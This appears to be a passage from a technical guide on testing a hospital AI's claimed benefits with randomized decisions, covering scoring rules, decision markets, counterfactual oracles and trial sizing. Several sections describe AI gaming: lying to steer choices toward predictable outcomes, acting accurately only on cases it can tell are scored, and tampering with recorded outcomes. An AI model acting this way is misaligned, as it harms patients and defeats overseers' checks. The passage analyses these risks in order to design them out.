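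Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public datasets that gave the outcome of every option. For each case, they revealed only one outcome, chosen at random. The outcome model alone had a large bias. Both weighted estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller overall error. Every option had the same known probability in these tests, as it could in a well-run lottery, so the results don't show how well the doubly robust estimator works when the log is faulty.

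### Comparing claimed with estimated benefit

The hospital can now test the AI's predictions of benefit. The analyst groups the cases by the benefit the AI predicted before the draw and estimates the average effect in each group. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, do this by giving every case a score, which is its outcome divided by the probability of the assignment it received, with a plus sign if the case was treated and a minus sign if it was not. The mean score in a group is an unbiased estimate of the average benefit there. A doubly robust score estimates the same benefit with less noise.

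Suppose an AI makes claims about 6,000 cases, and chance withholds its advice from half of the cases in each group of 2,000:

| Mean benefit claimed | Success with advice | Success without | Estimated benefit (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 76% | 70% | 6 points (± 3.9) |
| 8 points | 69% | 60% | 9 points (± 4.2) |
| 20 points | 64% | 50% | 14 points (± 4.3) |
| All cases: 10 points | 69.7% | 60% | 9.7 points (± 2.4) |

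The AI is right on average. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), which concerns models that simulate both outcomes for each person, tests the average by dividing the gap between the simulated and randomized effects by the gap's standard error. The result here is about 0.3, well below the 1.96 that would count against the AI. The framework then repeats the comparison within subgroups, where the AI's predictions are less accurate in this example. The AI predicts that the top group gains 18 points more than the bottom group, but the estimated difference is 8. If the advice is worth giving only when it adds at least 5 points, a hospital that trusted the predictions would deny it to the bottom group, who probably benefit enough.

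Analysts often express this as a slope, the change in estimated benefit for each point of claimed benefit. A slope of 1 is ideal, and the table gives about 0.44. In the financial aid trial, Athey and colleagues used a machine learning method to predict how much each student would gain from reminders and found slopes between 0.55 and 0.79, depending on the year, the data and the method. The predictions identified students who gained more, but they seem to have overstated the differences. Even with tens of thousands of students, the standard errors were between 0.22 and 0.29, so no single estimate rules out a slope of 1.

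An AI can also pass the check without being much use. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out that a constant prediction can be well calibrated. An AI that predicted a 10-point benefit for everyone in the table would be about right on average but wouldn't help the hospital choose whom to treat. The hospital should therefore look at how much the estimated benefit varies between groups, as well as how closely it matches the predictions.

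Summarizing the table by the mean squared gap between claimed and estimated benefit would overstate the AI's miscalibration, because squaring makes chance errors add up instead of cancel. In simulations by Xu and Yadlowsky, a perfectly calibrated model had a true error of zero, but this method estimated it at 0.22 on average with 500 cases and 0.05 with 4,000. They correct this by multiplying each case's own gap by the gap in its group, calculated without that case. The chance errors then cancel on average, and the estimate came within 0.01 of zero.

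They also recommend putting the burden of proof on the AI. The hospital should decide how much error it can tolerate and approve the AI only if the data rule out a larger error. If the hospital instead tested whether the error is exactly zero, the AI could pass just because the lottery was too small to detect even serious errors.

This can require a lot of data. Xu and Yadlowsky tested two models on 320,000 people from an advertising trial. The advertising added about 1.2 purchases or other "conversions" per thousand people. One model estimated the average effect at 0.015 per thousand, and the check easily detected the error. The other estimated it at 1.1. Its estimated calibration error was zero, but the upper limit on its typical error was 0.9 per thousand, three-quarters of the average effect.

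*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't require choosing groups. It sorts the cases from lowest to highest claimed benefit and tracks the running gap between the total estimated benefit and the total claimed. If the claims are accurate, the gap behaves like a random walk around zero, and a steady drift is evidence against them. In the paper's simulations with two equal arms, the test was weak with 500 cases, detected pronounced errors with 2,500 and worked well with 10,000.

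They tried it on a trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, using models fitted to patients outside the United States and tested on 17,168 patients inside it. A model fitted to about 1,300 patients clearly failed. It overestimated the benefit for the patients it ranked highest and underestimated it for those it ranked lowest, the same pattern as in the table. A model fitted to all 13,342 patients showed no clear fault, although the evidence against it was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

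### Faults that ruin the records

These estimates depend on the software having assigned cases as the log records. The simplest check is to count the cases in each arm. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an experiment that should have split 1,000 users evenly but recorded 600 in one arm and 400 in the other. A chi-square test, which compares observed with expected counts, puts the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance alone below one in a billion. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, about 6% of the company's experiments had group sizes that didn't match the intended split. Its platform hides the results of any experiment in which this probability falls below 0.0005.

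The missing cases are often the ones that the treatment affected most. Microsoft describes a test on MSN that increased the number of rotating cards on a page from 12 to 16. Engagement seemed to fall, but the group sizes didn't match. Some users had clicked so much on the longer version that a filter wrongly classified them as bots and removed them from the data. Once the team restored them, the data showed that engagement had risen.

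A hospital with several assignment probabilities has to count each kind of case separately. In the two-stakes example, a withheld group of 540 low-stakes and 60 high-stakes cases would match the expected total of 600, but 100 of those cases should be high-stakes. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40,000 lotteries, so someone may be moving high-stakes cases out of the withheld group. Swapping one patient for another wouldn't change the counts, so the analyst should also compare traits recorded before the draw, such as age and severity. A few small differences are normal. Athey and colleagues compared nine traits in each batch of students and found one significant difference, about what chance would produce.

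Overrides can also corrupt the log. Editors at MSN, for example, sometimes lock a story in place, and a careless log then records the editor's choice with the probability of the software's choice. When Agarwal and colleagues overrode 10% of actions in this way, estimated performance was off by a factor of 3. If the log records both the arm drawn and the action taken, the analyst can count how often they differ. If it records only the action, the analyst can look for actions that occur more or less often than their logged probabilities imply.

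An analyst who drops the overridden cases can get a misleading estimate even from a complete log. Suppose the withheld group has 100 high-stakes patients, and doctors give the advice anyway to the 20 most fragile. Of those 20, 4 succeed, compared with 46 of the other 80. Counting all 100 by assigned arm gives 50% success and a 10-point benefit from the advice. Leaving out the 20 raises the success rate to 57.5% and lowers the estimated benefit to 2.5 points, because the remaining patients were already healthier. If the advice helped any of the 20, even the 10-point estimate is lower than the benefit when doctors follow the draw.

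Outcomes can also go missing more often in one arm, which the analyst can detect by comparing the share of outcomes recorded in each. Suppose 20 of the 100 high-stakes outcomes without advice are missing, and 40 of the remaining 80 are successes. The true success rate without advice could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If the rate with advice is 60%, the benefit of the advice could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points.

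Sometimes outcomes are late rather than missing. If advised patients return for follow-up sooner than others, an early analysis will include a larger share of their recoveries. The Decision Service waits the same amount of time after every decision before using the record, and MSN set that time at 10 minutes. Agarwal and colleagues found that letting the clicks on two popular stories arrive early inflated estimated performance by a factor of 1.3. A hospital could count recoveries within 30 days of the lottery for every patient and leave out of both arms anyone who entered less than 30 days ago.

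The records don't show how often someone has analyzed them. An analyst who tests for an effect at the usual 5% level, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm after five evenly spaced looks. Daily checks of the group sizes also raise the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a test of those counts that stays valid however often anyone looks, and *Running High-Quality Experiments at Scale* (2022) describes a platform that has run a sequential test automatically since 2019. For the outcome, the hospital can either set the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each, or wait until the end. An outsider can verify that it did so only if the plan is public and the log records every analysis. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a checklist for reporting randomized trials, includes the trial's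 registration date and where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan.

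## Scoring an AI's predictions about the option not taken

A hospital that has compared an AI's predictions with outcomes will probably want to reward accuracy. It might train the AI to make smaller errors, keep the model with the best record, or tie the developer's fee to that record. Rewarding accuracy is risky when the predictions influence decisions. People choose the option that looks better and see only its outcome, so an AI can improve its score by steering them toward options whose outcomes are easy to predict.

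### How a false prediction can earn a better score

Suppose doctors are choosing between treatments A and B. The AI has correctly estimated that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, and the doctors choose whichever treatment the AI predicts is more likely to succeed. The AI's loss is the squared difference between its prediction for the chosen treatment and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

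If the AI states both probabilities honestly, the doctors choose A. The prediction is off by 0.5 whether A succeeds or fails, so the loss is 0.25. If the AI instead puts A's chance of success at 0.05, the doctors choose B, and nobody finds out that the prediction was false because no patient receives A. B fails nine times out of ten, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The false prediction lowers the AI's loss by almost two-thirds and the patients' chance of success from 50% to 10%.

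Squared error is normally a good way to score forecasts. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If the true probability is q and the prediction is r, the expected loss is

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

An honest prediction makes the second term zero. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which a weather forecaster can't change. But an AI whose predictions determine the choice can lower this term from 0.25 to 0.09 by getting B chosen instead of A.

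This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a hospital tries two models and keeps the one with the lower average loss, it will keep the one that undervalues A.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that pays experts for improving on its current forecast. The forecast gives solar power a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind power a 2/5 chance. One expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind and pays the expert nothing, because the expert has not improved the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company invests in solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

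### Dividing each score by the option's chance

The hospital can remove this incentive by choosing the treatment randomly, with a known, nonzero chance for each option, and dividing the AI's loss by the chance of the treatment drawn. With this correction, which inverse-probability estimation also applies to outcomes, the AI's expected loss is the same as if the hospital could see both outcomes for every patient.

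| Expected loss | Honest (A 0.5, B 0.1) | False (A 0.05, B 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better-looking option scored | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Prediction for A | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| Prediction for B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both, each score divided by its chance | 0.34 | 0.5425 |

The totals in the last row are the same whether the worse-looking treatment has a 50% or a 2% chance of being chosen. The hospital can therefore use the better-looking treatment almost all the time, and honest predictions will still give the AI its best average score.

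The drawback is noise, because the score is multiplied by 50 when the treatment given had only a 2% chance of being chosen. If the AI is honest, treatment B has the 2% chance, and a patient who receives B and recovers adds 40.5 to the AI's loss, although the prediction was correct. Estimating the AI's average loss to a given precision takes about 23 times as many decisions as it would with even chances.

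A false prediction can also go many decisions without causing a large loss. If the AI puts the chance of recovery under A at 0.05, A becomes the treatment with only a 2% chance of being assigned. The AI then takes a large loss only when a patient is assigned A and recovers, which happens in 1 decision out of 100 on average. There is a 37% probability that this never happens in 100 decisions, in which case the AI's total loss is about 9. An honest AI's expected loss over 100 decisions is 34.

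In a market, large scores mean large payments. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues show that the organizer's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance of any option approaches zero. They therefore set each option's minimum chance at the largest payment it could trigger, before scaling, divided by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, the option needs a chance of at least 2%. The organizer can give any remaining probability to the preferred option. If the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small.

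### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that in a market, no scoring formula can make an honest report about all the options strictly better than any other report unless every option always has a chance above zero of being chosen. Suppose that, given the final forecast, the organization will certainly not choose B. Two experts who agree about A but disagree about B then have the same expected score for any report they might make, because B's outcome never arises. The same report is therefore best for both experts, but it can't match what both believe about B.

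When there is only one adviser, some formulas allow the organization to rule out an option after certain predictions. But these predictions are rare, and a tiny change to any of them can produce one after which the organization must give every option some chance of being chosen. The researchers doubt that this exception is useful in practice.

They compare the organization to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know some questions are more likely to be graded, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the graded question's score by that chance.

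*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) notes that forecasters need only trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. The organization does not need to announce those chances.

This result matters for a common kind of lottery, which withholds a drug from some of the patients for whom the AI recommends it and never gives it to anyone else. The records are a fair test of the AI's claims about those patients, but if the hospital also rewards the AI for accuracy, the AI can do better by being dishonest. Let A be the drug and B be no drug. An honest AI recommends the drug, which enters the patient in the lottery, and has an expected loss of 0.34. If the AI instead reports the drug's chance of success as 0.05, it recommends no drug, the patient never enters the lottery, and the expected loss is 0.09. For honesty to give the lower expected loss, the hospital also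 has to give the drug to a few patients for whom the AI advises against it. A similar problem arises if doctors exclude patients because of what the AI predicted, so they should decide who is eligible before they see the prediction.

The proofs also assume that advisers care only about their expected score, not its variability, and have no other stake in the decision. A developer that earns money whenever doctors prescribe A has such a stake. Finally, the proofs cover only the score for the current prediction. An expert who makes several forecasts in the same market may gain by misleading others first and correcting them later.

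### Asking only for the best option

Chen and colleagues admit in the earlier of their two papers that a commitment to choose at random is hard to believe. In their example, a manager who prefers faster software developers must be willing to hire the slower of two. Software that makes and logs the random draw could make the commitment more credible, but the organization still has to accept the worse option some of the time.

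If the hospital only wants to know which option is best, it can follow the AI's recommendation every time instead of randomizing. Chen and colleagues propose a *recommendation rule*, under which a single expert recommends an option and receives a share of the result. If the hospital gives the AI one point per success, the AI earns an average of 0.5 points for recommending A and 0.1 for recommending B. Chen and colleagues prove that such rules exist for any organization that wants the highest expected value, and for some others.

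*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that the organization can strictly reward the expert only for a good recommendation and an honest estimate of the recommended option's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would favor predictable options. Suppose the best treatment has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one always has the same outcome. Under one common scoring rule, where higher scores are better, an honest prediction earns 0.1 on average for the best treatment and 1 for the bad one.

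The organization can obtain the estimate by selling shares in the result at a rising price. For example, the AI might state a success rate m for the treatment it recommends and receive

m × outcome − m²/2

This amounts to buying m shares that each pay 1 if the treatment succeeds, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to m. The AI expects to earn the most by buying until the price reaches its estimate of the chance of success, so the final price reveals that estimate. If the AI recommends A and honestly predicts a 0.5 chance of success, it earns 0.125 on average. It would earn only 0.045 if it exaggerated that chance to 0.9, and 0.005 if it recommended B with an honest prediction of 0.1.

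None of these payments depends on the AI's prediction for the treatment it does not recommend. An AI that recommends A could put B's success rate at 1% or 49% and earn the same amount. The hospital would get good recommendations from a knowledgeable AI, but it couldn't tell how much better A is than B, which it needs to know if A is expensive or has side effects.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggest a compromise for choices such as which research project to fund. The organization funds the project the AI recommends and another chosen at random, and rewards the AI according to how much better its project does than the random one. Over many repetitions, this also measures how much better the recommendations are than random choices, though not how much better they are than what the organization would have chosen. The method works only when the organization can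 try two options at once, which a doctor treating one patient usually cannot do.

### The dispute over conditional prediction markets

The same problem has caused a long argument about prediction markets. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to advise on decisions, an idea later called *futarchy* when applied to government. For example, a company could let people bet on its future share price in one market that counts only if the chief executive stays and another that counts only if they leave. The company acts on the prices, and everyone who bet in the market for the option not taken gets their money back.

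In 2025 the blogger Dynomight published a critique calling this a fundamental flaw, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Dynomight argued that the prices show what tends to accompany a decision, not what the decision causes. If boards mostly dismiss chief executives after hearing bad news, the share price in the "dismissed" market will be low even if dismissal helps. Others had made the point before. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes an imaginary US election in which the choice of president has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack, but the risk given one candidate's win differs from the risk given the other's.

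In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to a test case from Dynomight. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. A contract on either coin pays $1 if the organizer flips that coin and it lands heads. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The organizer then flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

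Given what people know at the start, coin A is the better choice, but a contract on B is worth more. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. A trader who is sure the price will move this way should pay almost $1 for a contract on B, even though B has only a 59% chance of landing heads. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders bid the price of B far above the price of A.

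Hanson agrees that it would be a mistake to base decisions on such prices, but he attributes the bias to traders setting prices before new information arrives and someone then using that information to decide. In the experiment, the information arrived before the market closed, so prices were no longer misleading at the close. Dynomight replied with a version in which each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and a 1-in-30 chance that everyone learns the truth about B, so the bias can last until the market closes.

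Hanson proposes avoiding that order of events. The organization can let insiders trade, announce the decision time just before it arrives, and base its decision on the prices at that time. If the timing is uncertain, it can hold a separate market before each point at which it might decide, with "wait" as one of the options.

This may be feasible for a company board, but it is harder in a hospital. A doctor usually examines the patient after the AI has made its prediction and then decides using both, which is the order Hanson warns against. To follow Hanson's advice, the hospital would have to enter everything the doctor knows before the AI predicts, and then decide by the prediction alone.

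Both sides accept that random decisions solve the problem, but a little randomness is not enough if the market still refunds bets on options that aren't picked. Suppose the organizer has a 10% chance of flipping the lower-priced coin. A contract on B would still be worth about 93 cents before the truth is known. It would be worth 59 cents only if the organizer ignored the prices and chose with even odds. Wang and Pfeiffer describe contracts that correct this. Buyers get no refund when the organizer picks another option, but a winning contract pays $1 divided by the probability that its option would be picked. If coin B always lands heads, it has a 90% chance of being flipped, so the contract pays $1.11. Before the truth is known, the contract is worth 0.59 × 0.9 × $1.11, or 59 cents.

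In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organization would otherwise make, because this seems much less harmful than making changes it had decided against. He expects the random rejections to give good estimates of what happens without a change, but they could leave a bias in the estimates of what happens with one. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. They would, because otherwise the market mixes random rejections with changes that the organization turned down for good reasons.

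*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes a more extreme version. The organization announces that in 99.9% of cases it will cancel all the bets and use the prices however it likes. In the other 0.1%, it will choose randomly among the options and settle the bets. Traders make or lose money only when the choice is random, so they have no reason to consider what else the choice might reveal.

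Few people will research a question for a one-in-a-thousand chance of being paid, so the post suggests multiplying the stakes by 1,000. An organization that would have put up $10,000 to attract traders would put up $10 million instead and get it back 99.9% of the time. The author estimates that an insurer could cover the risk for about $10,010. Commenters doubted that it would be this cheap, because money committed to the market can't earn interest elsewhere and traders might want more than 1,000 times the reward for such rare payments. One commenter also worried that people could manipulate the prices cheaply when bets hardly ever count. The author answered that the larger stakes would give other traders just as much reason, on average, to correct the prices.

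Another commenter suggested running 1,000 markets on different questions and randomly choosing one to settle, so that traders could use the same money in all of them. A hospital AI is in a similar position, since it makes thousands of predictions and doesn't need to be paid for each one. But at that rate, a hospital making 5,000 decisions a year would make only about five at random, which would produce very little evidence. A small chance of a large penalty can work as an incentive, but checking a claimed benefit takes many observed outcomes.

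### Hiding the prediction before scoring it

A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. If an AI predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares and customers may trust it more. An AI rewarded for accuracy would then benefit from making predictions that come true because people believe them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle* to prevent this. (An oracle is an AI that only answers questions.) In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it. In all other cases people read the answer, but the AI gets a reward of zero whatever happens. The reward is

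R = I_E × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the AI's answer and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². I_E is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The AI gets the highest expected reward by answering E(F | E), the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. Because a hidden answer can't influence F, there is nothing to gain from a self-fulfilling prediction.

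The test used 26 fictional companies whose profits would be 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a prediction. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise earn 6 earns 7.8 if the AI publicly predicts 6. The only public prediction that would come true for this company is 10.5.

A small neural network learned only from cases where its predictions were hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. When its predictions were public, companies earned 30% more than it predicted, because it was predicting what they would have earned without a prediction. Anyone who uses such an AI has to remember that its predictions don't account for the effect of publishing them.

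The AI's advice is withheld in the hidden cases, so the AI is predicting what happens when people go without it. A hospital needs to compare that with what happens when people receive the advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work produces useful answers only if someone tries the treatment in the hidden cases.

A hospital could combine the two ideas. In 2% of eligible cases, it would hide the AI's predictions, choose treatment A or B at random with equal probability, and divide the score for that treatment by 0.5. Within those cases, the expected loss is again 0.34 for an honest AI and 0.5425 for one that puts A's chance at 0.05. In the other 98%, doctors could use the predictions as they liked, and the AI would not be scored. The division would no more than double any score, though only one case in 50 would produce one.

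### Draws the AI cannot predict

All these schemes fail if the AI can tell which cases will count, because it could then be accurate in those cases and say anything in the rest. The AI might be able to tell if the hospital ran its lottery only on weekdays, or used a random number generator whose results the AI could work out.

The researcher Paul Christiano made this condition central to *counterfactual oversight*, in which an AI does what it predicts a person would have told it to do if consulted. In a random sample of cases, someone does consult the person, and the AI learns from the answer. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* compares this with the usual practice of training a system on labeled examples and then putting it to use, where the cases it meets later can differ from those it learned from. In Christiano's scheme, any case may be selected for training, but only after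 the AI has acted. If the AI can't predict the selection, the cases used for training can't differ noticeably from the rest.

This would be an easy way for a hospital to check a claim such as "a senior specialist would have agreed". It takes up a specialist's time, but no patient has to go without treatment. It can't show whether the specialist would have been right.

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) explains that the counterfactual oracle relies on the same random selection and argues that problems remain. For instance, the AI may perform badly while it adjusts to new kinds of cases, and training may produce a system that pursues something other than a low loss in the current case.

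In a comment on the post, Alex Turner objected that a score is the output of a physical system, which the AI might be able to influence. In a hospital, an AI with access to patient records could improve its score by changing the recorded outcome. Dai had assumed that this couldn't happen if a simple program compared a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome, but he later doubted it. An AI that aims to predict correctly and one that aims for a good recorded score behave identically until they have an opportunity to tamper, so the hospital can't tell from good scores which kind it has. The hospital can remove the most obvious opportunity by keeping the outcome records where the AI can't write to them.

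Using several AIs creates another difficulty. One commenter imagined several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market and hide its answers at different times. When one oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers are still public and still move prices, so the oracles learn from outcomes that predictions have influenced. To prevent this, the groups would have to use a shared random draw to hide their answers at the same time. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against asking a second AI the same question whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first AI would then be predicting what happens when people read the second one's answer.

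The commenters also discussed whether an AI might accept a worse score now for better scores later. One described a training method that scrambles a model completely whenever it fails and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. Over time this favors models that arrange for their own future success, even though each update depends only on the current case. Christiano replied that most common training methods are known to optimize, at least roughly, for each case separately. Even with these methods, an organization such as a hospital rewards performance across cases if it reviews its AI once a year and keeps the model with the best total score.

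## Choosing how many decisions to randomize

The size of the group that doesn't get the AI's advice determines how precise the evidence is and how many people go without advice that may be good. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 eligible cases a year, and 70% succeed if doctors follow the AI, compared with 65% if they decide without it.

### Precision and cost

| Exploration rate | Cases withheld | 95% margin on the benefit | Successes lost |
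|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ± 9.4 points | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | ± 3.1 points | 50 |
| 20% | 2,000 | ± 2.3 points | 100 |
| 50% | 5,000 | ± 1.8 points | 250 |

Every additional 100 withheld cases cost 5 successes, however many the hospital has already withheld. The precision that each additional case buys keeps shrinking. With n of N cases withheld, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / n + 0.70 × 0.30 / (N − n))

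While n is small, the first term makes up most of the total, so halving the margin requires about four times as many withheld cases. As n grows, the second term matters too, because each case added to one group is taken from the other. Raising the exploration rate from 1% to 10% loses 45 successes and narrows the margin by 6.3 points, while raising it from 10% to 50% loses another 200 and narrows the margin by only 1.3 points. Beyond about 51%, withholding more cases widens the margin.

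The hospital would have an 18% chance of detecting the real benefit with statistical significance if it randomized 1% of decisions, and an 88% chance if it randomized 10%.

Detecting rare harms requires far more cases, so the 10% lottery can show that the advice works without showing that it is safe. Suppose the advice doubles the rate of a serious complication, from 1 in 1,000 patients to 2 in 1,000. With two equal arms, an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gain in success requires about 1,400 patients in each arm, while the same chance of detecting the extra complications requires about 23,500. In the 10% lottery, the hospital can expect one complication among the 1,000 withheld cases. There is a 37% chance that it will see none, and a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate without advice as high as 3 in 1,000, which is above the rate with advice.

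### What the evidence is worth in later decisions

The table doesn't show whether a margin of 3.1 points is worth 50 successes. That depends on what the hospital will do with the answer, since evidence benefits patients only if it changes a later decision for the better. Health economists calculate this benefit using *value of information* methods. The *expected value of sample information* is the outcome the hospital can expect if it chooses after seeing the data, minus the outcome it can expect if it chooses now:

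E_data[ max over options of E(outcome | data) ] − max over options of E(outcome)

The expected net benefit of sampling, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls it, is the expected value of the data minus the cost of getting it.

Suppose the hospital will have another 10,000 cases next year. It knows from experience that 70% succeed with the advice. It thinks there is an 80% chance that 65% would succeed without it, and a 20% chance that 75% would. If it had to choose now, it would keep the advice, for an expected gain of 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). If it could learn the true rate first, it would drop the advice if that rate were 75%, and so avoid a 5-point loss. This would add 0.2 × 5 = 1 point on average, or 100 successes next year, which is the most that any lottery could add.

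A real lottery sometimes gives the wrong answer. With 100 withheld cases, the hospital should drop the advice if 74 or more of them succeed. This happens about 64% of the time if the advice is harmful and 3.5% of the time if it is helpful, so the evidence is worth 0.2 × 5 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 5 × 0.035 = 0.5 points per case next year. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

| Cases withheld this year | Successes gained next year | Successes lost this year | Net |
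|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | 3 | 47 |
| 500 | 97 | 15 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 150 | −50 |

The best number of cases to randomize is between 400 and 500, or 4% to 5% of this year's cases. After randomizing 1,000, the hospital makes nearly every decision correctly, so the other 4,000 cases in the last row improve its decisions very little.

A lottery can also be too small to be useful, as the first row shows. With 10 withheld cases, the hospital would drop the advice only if all 10 succeeded, which would happen only 6% of the time even if the advice were harmful. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the return grows faster and faster as a test gets larger, then more slowly. In this example, the value per withheld case is highest at about 75 cases. An organization with many models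 to check may therefore learn more by testing some of them properly than by giving each a handful of cases. But according to research summarized in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), small tests of many ideas work better when a few ideas are extraordinarily good, because even a small test can pick those out.

These results depend heavily on the hospital's initial beliefs. If it were 99% sure that the advice helps, perfect evidence would add only 5 expected successes next year, and withholding the advice in 100 cases would lose about as many, so no lottery would be worthwhile. An AI's developer is likely to be more confident than a regulator, so the two can disagree about the right size even if they agree on the arithmetic. They should write down their beliefs and try the calculation with both sets.

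### When the best size is zero

The value of evidence is proportional to the number of decisions it will inform. In the example, if fewer than about 600 cases remained after this year, no lottery of any size would be worth running. The hospital also has to pay for software and staff, which raises that minimum.

Evidence can be worthless even with many cases to come if no plausible result would change the policy. For example, if the hospital were certain that the success rate without the advice was between 65% and 68%, it would keep the advice whatever the results of the lottery. The results also wouldn't change the policy if a contract or regulation required the hospital to keep using the AI, although they might still help other hospitals.

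In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) found both situations in one dataset. They studied a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, supposing that doctors had tested it on only 500 American patients. They measured success by *net benefit*, which counts the high-risk patients the model correctly identifies and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The penalty depends on the predicted risk at which doctors would treat. Doctors who treat at a 2% risk, for example, will accept 49 false alarms to catch one patient who would die.

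At that threshold, knowing the model's true performance would be worth the equivalent of 1,004 more correctly identified patients a year, assuming that the choice affected all of the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States. A further study of 1,000 patients would capture about 80% of this value, and little was left to gain beyond 4,000. But when doctors treated only at a risk of 5% or 10%, more data had no value. Using the model already looked so much better than treating everyone or no one that further results would not have changed the choice. (These studies only compare predictions with outcomes. A lottery also has to justify what it withholds.)

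The number of future cases is hard to predict when models change quickly. A randomized trial typically takes a year or more, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* warns that the model may be out of date by the end. The definition of the outcome may also change. Experts redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

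Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, criticize the usual practice of picking a seemingly arbitrary number of years over which evidence will be useful. They recommend modeling future changes in technology, prices and knowledge explicitly. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) models one such change by treating the number of future patients as random and counting only those who come before a strong competitor to the drug being tested arrives.

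Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a month and a 10% chance each month of replacing its AI. A three-month lottery has a 73% chance of finishing before the replacement. If it does, the AI would remain in use for about ten more months, so the expected number of later cases is about 7,300. For a year-long lottery, the expected number is 2,800. The hospital may do better to withhold a larger share of cases over a shorter time.

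### A test size for choosing, not for proving

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. That calculation doesn't include how many people the decision will affect. It also counts all mistakes as equally serious, although choosing the worse of two nearly identical options does very little harm.

Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, instead calculate the test size that gives the best total outcome. A company shows each of two options to n of its N customers, then gives everyone else the option that did better. Let s be the standard deviation of outcomes between customers, and let σ describe how far the average outcome of an option might be from what the company expects. The expected gain over choosing an option at random is

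(N − 2n) × σ² / √(π × (σ² + s²/n))

The first factor is the number of people left to benefit, which falls as the test grows. The rest is the gain for each of them, which rises toward a ceiling as the choice becomes more reliable. The product is greatest when

n = √( (N/4) × (s/σ)² + (¾ × (s/σ)²)² ) − ¾ × (s/σ)²

Their first example uses past data from 2,101 website tests. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the formula gives 2,284 visitors per version, while a conventional test able to detect a 2% relative improvement requires 18,468. The smaller test picks the worse version 10% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the larger one, but it leads to 476 more clicks because more visitors see the winner. The gap in test size is even greater when outcomes are noisy. In an advertising example with a million customers, the formula gives 11,391 people per group, while a conventional test would require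 more than 4.7 million.

In a hospital where the advice might plausibly change success rates by about 5 percentage points in either direction (s = 0.466, σ = 0.035), the formula gives 546 cases per arm when N is 10,000 and 1,205 when N is 40,000. Quadrupling the number of cases slightly more than doubles the size of the test, so the share of cases in the test falls from 11% to 6%. *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* (2018) reports that the best trial size grows with the square root of the population for a wide range of outcomes, including continuous measurements, yes-or-no results and counts.

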